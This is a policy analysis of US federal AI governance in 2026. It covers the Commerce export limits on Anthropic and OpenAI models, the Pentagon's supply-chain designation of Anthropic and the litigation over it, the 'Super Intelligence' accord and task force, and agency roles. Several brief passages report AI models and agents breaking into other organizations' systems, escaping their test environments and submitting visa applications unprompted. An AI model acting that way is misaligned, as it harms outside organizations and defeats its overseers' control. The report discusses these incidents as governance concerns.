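OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials had requested a limited release, so OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had given the officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limits "bad news" on X and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

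According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they were the best way to reach a broad release. The administration approved that release on July 8.

After June 12, many people in the industry wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the treatment of GPT-5.6 as the answer. That treatment shows that officials wanted a say over other companies' models too, but they made a request to OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. One possible reason is that OpenAI consulted them before launch, while Fable 5 was already on the market when Amazon raised the alarm. Another is the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. After the June 12 letter, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company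 out.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

That dispute began over contract terms. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." It agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

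On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology and would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3.

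The economic departments went along with this. On March 2 Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but about six weeks later it was asking for access to Mythos.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different procedures for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It has won one and lost the other.

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military systems through imported technology. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not authorize the secretary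 to ban a company from other agencies or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, where he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this argument, because no one disputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued mainly that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

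The court ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated section 3252. It noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on March 4, the day after the formal determination, that they were "very close" to a deal. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that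 the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the words of the statute suggest that Congress had different threats in mind. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, complained that the ruling lets more conduct count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

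On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

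The two rulings are partly compatible, since they concern different statutes and the California court also dealt with Trump's and Hegseth's much broader bans. Together they allow the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but not to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from Pentagon contractors' other business. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the appeals court found that Hegseth had not violated it.

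The Pentagon's power comes from being a customer. It can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model to the public, but the company could lose defense contractors as customers. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now has "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime." In his view, no single step created it, but officials now decide what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, and developers have seen what happened to Anthropic.

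He worries most about secrecy. He suggests that officials could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a model whose competitor is partly owned by the president's family. Conner adds in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still doesn't know which models the unpublished framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

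Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Days before the June 12 letter, Amodei had similarly asked for the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism.

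People with different politics have concluded that the government's approach amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary approval system from the start. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

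The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the June order disclaims licensing. It says it used export controls as a last resort against a specific danger and lifted them when the danger had passed. Its allies also deny any connection between the Pentagon dispute and the June 12 letter, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

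This reply is correct about the formal rules. No regulation requires developers in general to get permission before releasing a model, and the one explicit license requirement lasted less than three weeks. The reply is less convincing about how companies have to behave in practice. By Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic refused, and the government then used compulsion. Any developer that has read this account will hesitate to refuse the next request. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the letter.

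The word "licensing" still overstates the government's control in some ways. The framework reportedly exempts open models. A licensing law would also give companies a published standard, a deadline and usually an appeal, none of which developers currently have. The best test would be a company that declined a review and released its model anyway, but no such case has become public.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

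Commerce's power over released models depends heavily on whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American server receives an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested that the answer was no in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. They treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in late June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

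Congress seems to have had the same understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release" in the deemed-export rule, which applies only when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not enough. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

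Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should create a deemed export if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't.

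Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify when a model gives them to a foreigner. This argument would avoid the question of whether the user receives the model. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole, not just their dangerous answers. To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

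The letter's two legal grounds raise further problems. One, a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, is a weak basis for cutting off a lawyer in Canada. The other, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But that section also provides for an interagency process to identify those technologies, so Kessler's statement that no review was required is open to challenge.

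Commerce could strengthen the legal basis for future controls by publishing a rule with technical thresholds, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then know in advance which models would likely need a license.

The Treasury would probably have had an even weaker case than Commerce. The sanctions law does not let the president restrict "informational materials," which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of Commerce's is-informed letter. The Treasury is familiar with the idea of restricting remote access, though, because its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

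### Free speech and the limits on court review

A requirement to get government permission before publishing is normally one of the hardest restrictions to defend under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, programmers used this argument to challenge export licenses for encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed with one of them in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before there was a final ruling.

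Model weights are less like ordinary speech than code written by a programmer, because they are numbers produced by training that no one can read as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A model's answers look more like speech, and users could claim a right to receive information. The government would reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of what anyone wrote with it.

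Anthropic's retaliation claim against the Pentagon concerned public statements by the company and its executives, so it did not depend on whether a model counts as speech. Much of the evidence came from Trump's and Hegseth's own posts. A similar claim against Commerce would be harder to prove because Lutnick cited a security risk, another company had reported a problem, and OpenAI soon faced limits too.

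Export controls are also harder to challenge in court. Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provision that lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions, which the California court used against the Pentagon. A company challenging Commerce generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and the Supreme Court stressed in 2025 how rarely the second argument succeeds. Commerce's position on hosted models could therefore be difficult to overturn even if it is legally doubtful.

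Anthropic negotiated with Commerce, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to strike down the letter, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the government could argue that the case was moot. Commerce can end other cases the same way, because a court may take months to rule and a company that has lost its main product needs it back within days or weeks.

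## Who has led federal AI policy since October 2026?

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon each used its own legal powers against Anthropic while the White House had not replaced David Sacks as AI czar. In the fall of 2026, Trump obtained voluntary promises from six AI companies and assigned a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to follow up on them.

### The order and the accord of September 29

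On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other official documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The order's term covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, including spam filters.

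Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term and changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline fell on November 28. Changing the legal definition could have more effect than changing the name, because several laws on AI research and standards depend on the current definition, but only Congress can adopt a new one. Giella reported that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December. Trump defended his term on December 4 but added, "Sometimes it might be too super."

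The day he signed the order, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company some accounts identify as xAI and others as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

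The companies made four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers of control:

1. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models don't break into computer systems unintentionally.
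2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into systems followed disclosures by three AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

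The accord has no penalties and originally had no dates. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

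In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Those promises also covered outside testing, but not the role of company boards. The newer accord borrows more from how large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee that hears from all of them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

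Trump announced the task force on social media on October 4. According to Fortune, he said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. He named four officials to lead it.

| Official | Regular job | Role in the task force | Powers over AI developers in the regular job |
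|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; runs the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | None |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Vice chair | The commission can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's technology chief | Vice chair; builds a system for companies to report incidents | Influence over what the Pentagon buys |
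| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency | Vice chair; consults the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries | None |

The members also include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent. It is unclear whether the National Economic Council (NEC) has a seat. The names reported, which may not be the full membership, do not include its director, Kevin Hassett, or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the model reviews and had used the strongest legal power against a developer that year.

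The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that post in October, but Stephen Miller took over after the November elections, so the task force presumably now reports to him.

Ferguson's role is awkward because the FTC, according to Stan, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The two companies are supposed to cooperate with a task force whose vice chair may later take action against them. The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and would be an obvious candidate to do some of the outside audits in the accord.

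### The charter and the 120-day deadline

The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period for it to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry.

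The members also agreed to commission a separate report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability."

Choosing the science council gives the industry a large part in assessing its own risks. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members in March included Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who both later signed the accord. They know far more about the technology than most officials do, but they also have a financial interest in the council's conclusions, particularly on accountability. Sacks will be able to influence both the council's report and the task force that receives it.

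*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) repeats a White House account, cited by Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders nevertheless warned the companies that week against late notification and inadequate fixes, and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

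Michael's reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Companies may hesitate to use it. Anthropic, for example, would now be sending evidence of its own failures to the official who wrote the Pentagon's memo on why the company was a supply-chain risk. A federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

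A company would also want to know whether the FTC could see its report. The 2015 information-sharing law protects reports about cyber threats, but it might not cover an account of a model applying for visas.

### The deadlines agreed on December 3

The task force met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates for the accord. Semafor first reported the dates, citing a Trump administration official, and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

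| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is following the accord |

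The commitments remain voluntary, and the one on the board committee is worded more weakly than the rest. Each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet by the deadline, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. This could work well if the auditor helps identify weak standards before the company adopts them. But the standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones and all pass their audits. The companies promised in September to meet regularly and develop common standards, which would reduce this problem if they did it before the audits.

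Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline. The task force will therefore probably have to make its recommendations in February without knowing what the audits found. At most, it will know whether the companies hired auditors, wrote standards and held meetings.

The group also discussed cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication and payments secret. The officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat."

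### What may an intelligence chief do?

Congress created the position of director of national intelligence in 2004, after investigations of the September 11 attacks found that intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. By law (50 U.S.C. 3023 and 3024), the director heads the intelligence community, advises the president on intelligence, sets priorities for collecting and analyzing it, and oversees much of the budget. These powers all apply inside the government, and none lets Clayton inspect a model, require an audit or stop a release.

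The same law keeps the director's office out of the Executive Office of the President, which includes the NEC and the National Security Council. This doesn't prevent the president from asking the director to chair a committee, but Congress evidently wanted some distance between the official who supplies intelligence and the staff who use it to make policy. The law also calls for intelligence that is objective and "independent of political considerations."

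Clayton's two jobs make this harder. As director, he oversees the analysts who judge how close Chinese developers are to the American frontier and how much damage a foreign government could do with a model, and as chair of the task force he has to recommend a policy that depends heavily on those judgments. Analysts who know what he has recommended may hesitate to contradict it. But Clayton can see classified evidence that Hassett or Kupor might not, and a policy on frontier models would be worse without it.

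Intelligence agencies also face limits on what they may do at home, many of which date from the 1970s, when Congress revealed that the CIA and NSA had spied on American citizens. The CIA has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, and no internal security functions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order for electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The director of national intelligence can set priorities for what agencies collect under that act, but can't order the surveillance unless another law or an executive order allows it.

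Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, adds protections for "United States persons," a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country. Agencies may collect and keep information about them only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about these persons' domestic activities.

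Suppose Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's model. Investigating the theft is ordinary counterintelligence, and the agencies may use many of their tools. If the company's model breaks into an American hospital's network with no foreign involvement, the agencies have a much weaker basis for collecting information about the company. The FBI could investigate a possible crime and the FTC could investigate the company's business practices, but Clayton couldn't direct the NSA to read the company's engineers' email to find out whether the company had reported the incident honestly.

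Reagan's order allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. This makes a voluntary system much easier for an intelligence chief to run than a compulsory one, because the company chooses what to hand over. But the company's consent might not be enough, because the records of an incident could include conversations between the model and thousands of American customers, who never agreed to share them with an intelligence agency.

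Trump could amend Reagan's order by himself, but only Congress could change the surveillance act or give the CIA police powers.

### Why the task force can recommend but not regulate

A president can ask officials to meet, study a problem and give advice without permission from Congress. Imposing binding rules on private companies generally requires an agency authorized by statute, which usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan reported when Trump announced it. Its charter can set out how the members will work together but can't give them new powers.

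Funding is another constraint, because for decades Congress's annual spending laws have generally barred agencies from pooling money for an interagency group that Congress has not approved. Members can contribute their own time and their agencies' staff, but they would have difficulty building a permanent regulator this way.

If the task force wanted to make incident reporting mandatory, for example, it could recommend a bill to Congress. It could also suggest that Commerce use the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration did, or that the Pentagon require reporting in its contracts. Each option would depend on Congress or an agency to act, and companies could challenge an agency's rule in court.

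Kupor told Curi that one possible result is to divide AI regulation among several agencies, but that it was too early to know. He was skeptical of a detailed law, arguing that it would assume "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. That concern is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, but it applies less to a law that lets an agency update its rules, which is how Congress regulates many other technical subjects.

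### Self-policing and securities law

Kupor and other officials think self-policing will have more force than it appears to. According to Curi, they argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law that can rival traditional government oversight. Clayton knows securities law well. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and in 2025 became the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, whose office handles many securities fraud cases.

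The argument depends on what a company knows and what it tells investors. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits a company from making a materially false or misleading statement, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor, in connection with the sale of securities. A person who sues must generally show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. That is hard to show if nobody inside the company examined the problem.

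An audit would change this. Suppose an auditor tells a board committee in writing that the company can't reliably stop its agents from leaving their test environment. If the company then assures investors that its agents are securely contained, and one of them causes an expensive disaster, the audit report would be strong evidence that the company knew its assurance was false. Investors and the SEC could sue. The executives would therefore have a personal reason to fix the problem or describe it honestly.

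The board committee adds legal pressure because state corporate law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who ignored an auditor's warning could face a similar claim.

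This incentive is real but limited. Securities law protects investors, so it gives no remedy to a hospital whose network an AI agent has damaged. It also works mostly after the harm has happened. A company can often avoid liability by saying nothing, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia must make regular disclosures because their shares trade publicly. Private companies have far fewer disclosure duties, although the ban on fraud still applies to them.

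The risk of lawsuits could also make the audits worse. If a critical report may become evidence against a company, the company has a reason to hire a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor examines or ask for findings by telephone. Financial auditing had a similar problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and making executives vouch for their companies' internal controls. AI auditors have no comparable inspector, and the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

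Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could also enforce the promises. If a company falsely advertises that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive practice. The agency would have a harder time bringing a case over the vaguer parts of the accord, such as whether a company's controls are good enough.

### Did authority move to the security officials?

Security officials clearly gained formal authority. The June order did not mention the director of national intelligence, but four months later Clayton was chairing the White House's main AI group. Michael controls the reporting system, and Cairncross, whom Bessent had considered too slow in the spring, helps run work on the accord. Bessent is a member of the group but not one of its four leaders, and the NEC may not be a member.

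But many of the participants, including Bessent, Sacks, Michael and Cairncross, argued over the June order and are now supposed to settle their differences in one group. Curi expects any new rules to emerge from a fight between these camps. She says Clayton's job is to bring some cohesion to their work, as he does with the intelligence agencies.

The leaders also have backgrounds in business and finance, so calling this a takeover by spies is misleading. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was an executive at Uber. So far they have preferred to use auditors, board committees and disclosure, which come from corporate governance rather than intelligence work.

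An official's department does not reliably predict their position on AI policy. According to Curi, Bessent has encouraged some oversight of AI even though he runs an economic department. Michael, a Pentagon official, and Sacks are among those who worry that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. In May, White House officials had said Michael was among those who wanted greater barriers around the most dangerous models. Both accounts can be right, since someone may want to keep a particular model away from China while opposing general rules for American developers.

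The legal powers have also mostly stayed with the Treasury, the NSA and Commerce. The new task force can influence how officials there use those powers, especially if the president backs its recommendations, but Clayton can't use them himself. To move authority in a lasting way, Trump would have to rewrite the June order's assignments or get Congress to pass a law.

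## Should an economic department, a security agency or a new regulator be in charge?

The White House task force has until February 2027 to report on what the federal government should be responsible for in AI. Many people outside it have already taken positions: some want the Treasury to lead, others the National Security Agency (NSA), and others the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI. Still others want Congress to create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Much of this debate began as criticism of Executive Order 14409, in which Trump divided the work among several agencies.

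### Criticism of the June order

Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the arrangement a "three-headed hydra" in comments published the day after Trump signed the order. He thought splitting the work between economic and security agencies reflected the nature of the technology but would cause constant friction. For that reason, he thought the White House chief of staff should keep coordinating the work. He called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-lead, given its experience.

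Remler's description fits section 3 of the order, which has three joint leads and no way to settle a dispute between them. It fits the rest of the order less well, because the clearinghouse for software flaws and the decision about which models are covered each have a single lead. Remler is also right about CAISI, which the order never names. But Commerce was reportedly managing the reviews by October, so CAISI may be doing much of the work without the authority to settle a disagreement with the NSA.

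Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS questioned whether the Treasury should lead the clearinghouse. They pointed out that much of the government's cybersecurity expertise is in the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Trump told the Treasury only to consult on the clearinghouse. But the Pentagon and Homeland Security co-lead the testing framework.

Mehta and Williams also objected to the chief of staff's role in designating covered models, which they took as a sign that politics came before technical skill. The text gives this objection less support, because the three departments must consult the chief of staff about the tests and the threshold, but the NSA director can determine whether a model is covered without doing so.

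The Brennan Center was more worried about whether the agencies could do the work. It complained that the order does not explain how CISA or the NSA will find the staff to test models. The complaint is nearly right, although Trump did order more hiring of cybersecurity specialists across the government. He did not assign any of them to either agency.

CISA shrank from roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to roughly 2,400 a year later. A further cut is proposed for fiscal year 2027. Michelle Nie of CNAS puts it at $707 million, about 70 times what Congress approved in January 2026 to expand CAISI. The NSA has mostly escaped such cuts, but the Brennan Center argues that a political purge of the agency's leaders in 2025 could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate the work.

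James Sanders, also of CNAS, pointed out that the framework covers only models that a company plans to release to outsiders, a gap that changing the lead agency would not close. AI companies also use new models internally, for example to help with research, and Sanders warned that the order could push them to do more of this. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer showed that a model can damage other organizations' systems before its release.

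### The case for the Treasury

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the main advocate of a large role for his department, though he has made the case more by taking on work than by publishing a plan. The case for Treasury is that it already works with banks and their regulators, and that companies are willing to talk to Bessent. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Treasury may also be one of the few departments with capacity left after the government's cuts.

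An economic department may also be better at weighing the harm caused by delay. People will blame a security agency if it approves a model that hackers then use to shut down a power grid, but few will notice what they missed if it holds back a harmless model for three months. This gives the agency's officials a reason to be too cautious. Treasury officials have less reason to be, because they hear from businesses every day.

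The best argument against putting the Treasury in charge is that it knows banks rather than AI models. The Brennan Center accepts that the Treasury understands threats to banking but argues that it lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. An economic department can also be too lenient, especially if, like the Treasury, it has spent the year encouraging banks to adopt AI. These are good reasons not to let the Treasury judge what a model can do, but they matter less if it only chairs the meetings where specialists report their findings.

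### The case for the NSA

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, gives one of the better arguments for putting security officials at the center of testing, though he does not argue that the agency should regulate the industry. In Ferren and Nguyen's assessment of the order, he points out that without early access, the government cannot see what the companies' unreleased models can do. He thinks the companies find "existential risk in every corner" because they lack the experience to judge which threats are real, while security officials lack the technical depth to recognize which ones are new. Each side could correct the other's mistakes if they tested models together.

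Nguyen also thinks the government needs practice reviewing AI models. Its methods for testing weapons don't work well on a system that behaves unpredictably and changes with every update, and he expects security agencies to need new methods for decades. He wants them to examine a model together with the tools and data connected to it, because a model that seems unremarkable alone may be dangerous when it can act on real networks. He warns that if the definition of a covered model is too broad, the reviews will overwhelm the few people qualified to do them.

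Remler objected to the clause that lets the NSA director decide which models are covered, writing that giving an intelligence agency this role may send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which are among America's closest intelligence partners, had received access to Mythos only that week. A government that already worries about depending on Washington may be even less willing to buy a model after the NSA has had access to it for a month.

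Secrecy is the other problem. Sanders wrote that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for hacking. He also explained that the threshold will be hard to set, because a fixed one will cover more models every year as more developers reach it, while a rising one will cover only the leaders. When the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has chosen a fixed or rising threshold, or whether it treats companies equally.

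The NSA's expertise also covers only part of the problem. The agency is well suited to judging whether a model can hack into a bank, but not whether it can help someone make a biological virus. This suggests that the NSA should run the hacking tests but not make the final decision on the model.

### The case for CAISI

CAISI, Remler's preferred candidate, has already tested models from the main developers, who worked with it voluntarily. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists CAISI's pre-release tests among the existing "building blocks" of a national safety system. OpenAI has an interest in supporting CAISI, since companies can more easily accept a tester that cannot block a release. Still, a civilian office can publish its methods and work with foreign governments more easily than the NSA can.

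In the same document, OpenAI writes that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would have to borrow most of these from other agencies.

CAISI's size is a more serious objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed testing requirement would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity," because the center would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, officials would have to delay models for no good reason or let them through untested.

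Some people would therefore rather have private organizations do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that more money for CAISI would not be enough because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The article says a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work, but they depend on whatever access the companies grant them. It argues that licensing these groups would attract money and talent to the field.

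*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would instead have the government do the checking first, since no private market for this work exists yet. The government would then hand the work over gradually if good private firms appeared. Starting with the government seems safer for the next few years. There are only about five frontier developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing on this scale could be faster and more independent than building a new industry. The main drawback is that CAISI would need a far larger budget almost immediately.

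CAISI would also need a firmer legal basis, because no statute requires it to exist and a Commerce secretary could close it. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee would require the secretary to establish a similar body, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, within 60 days.

### The case for a regulator that can block models

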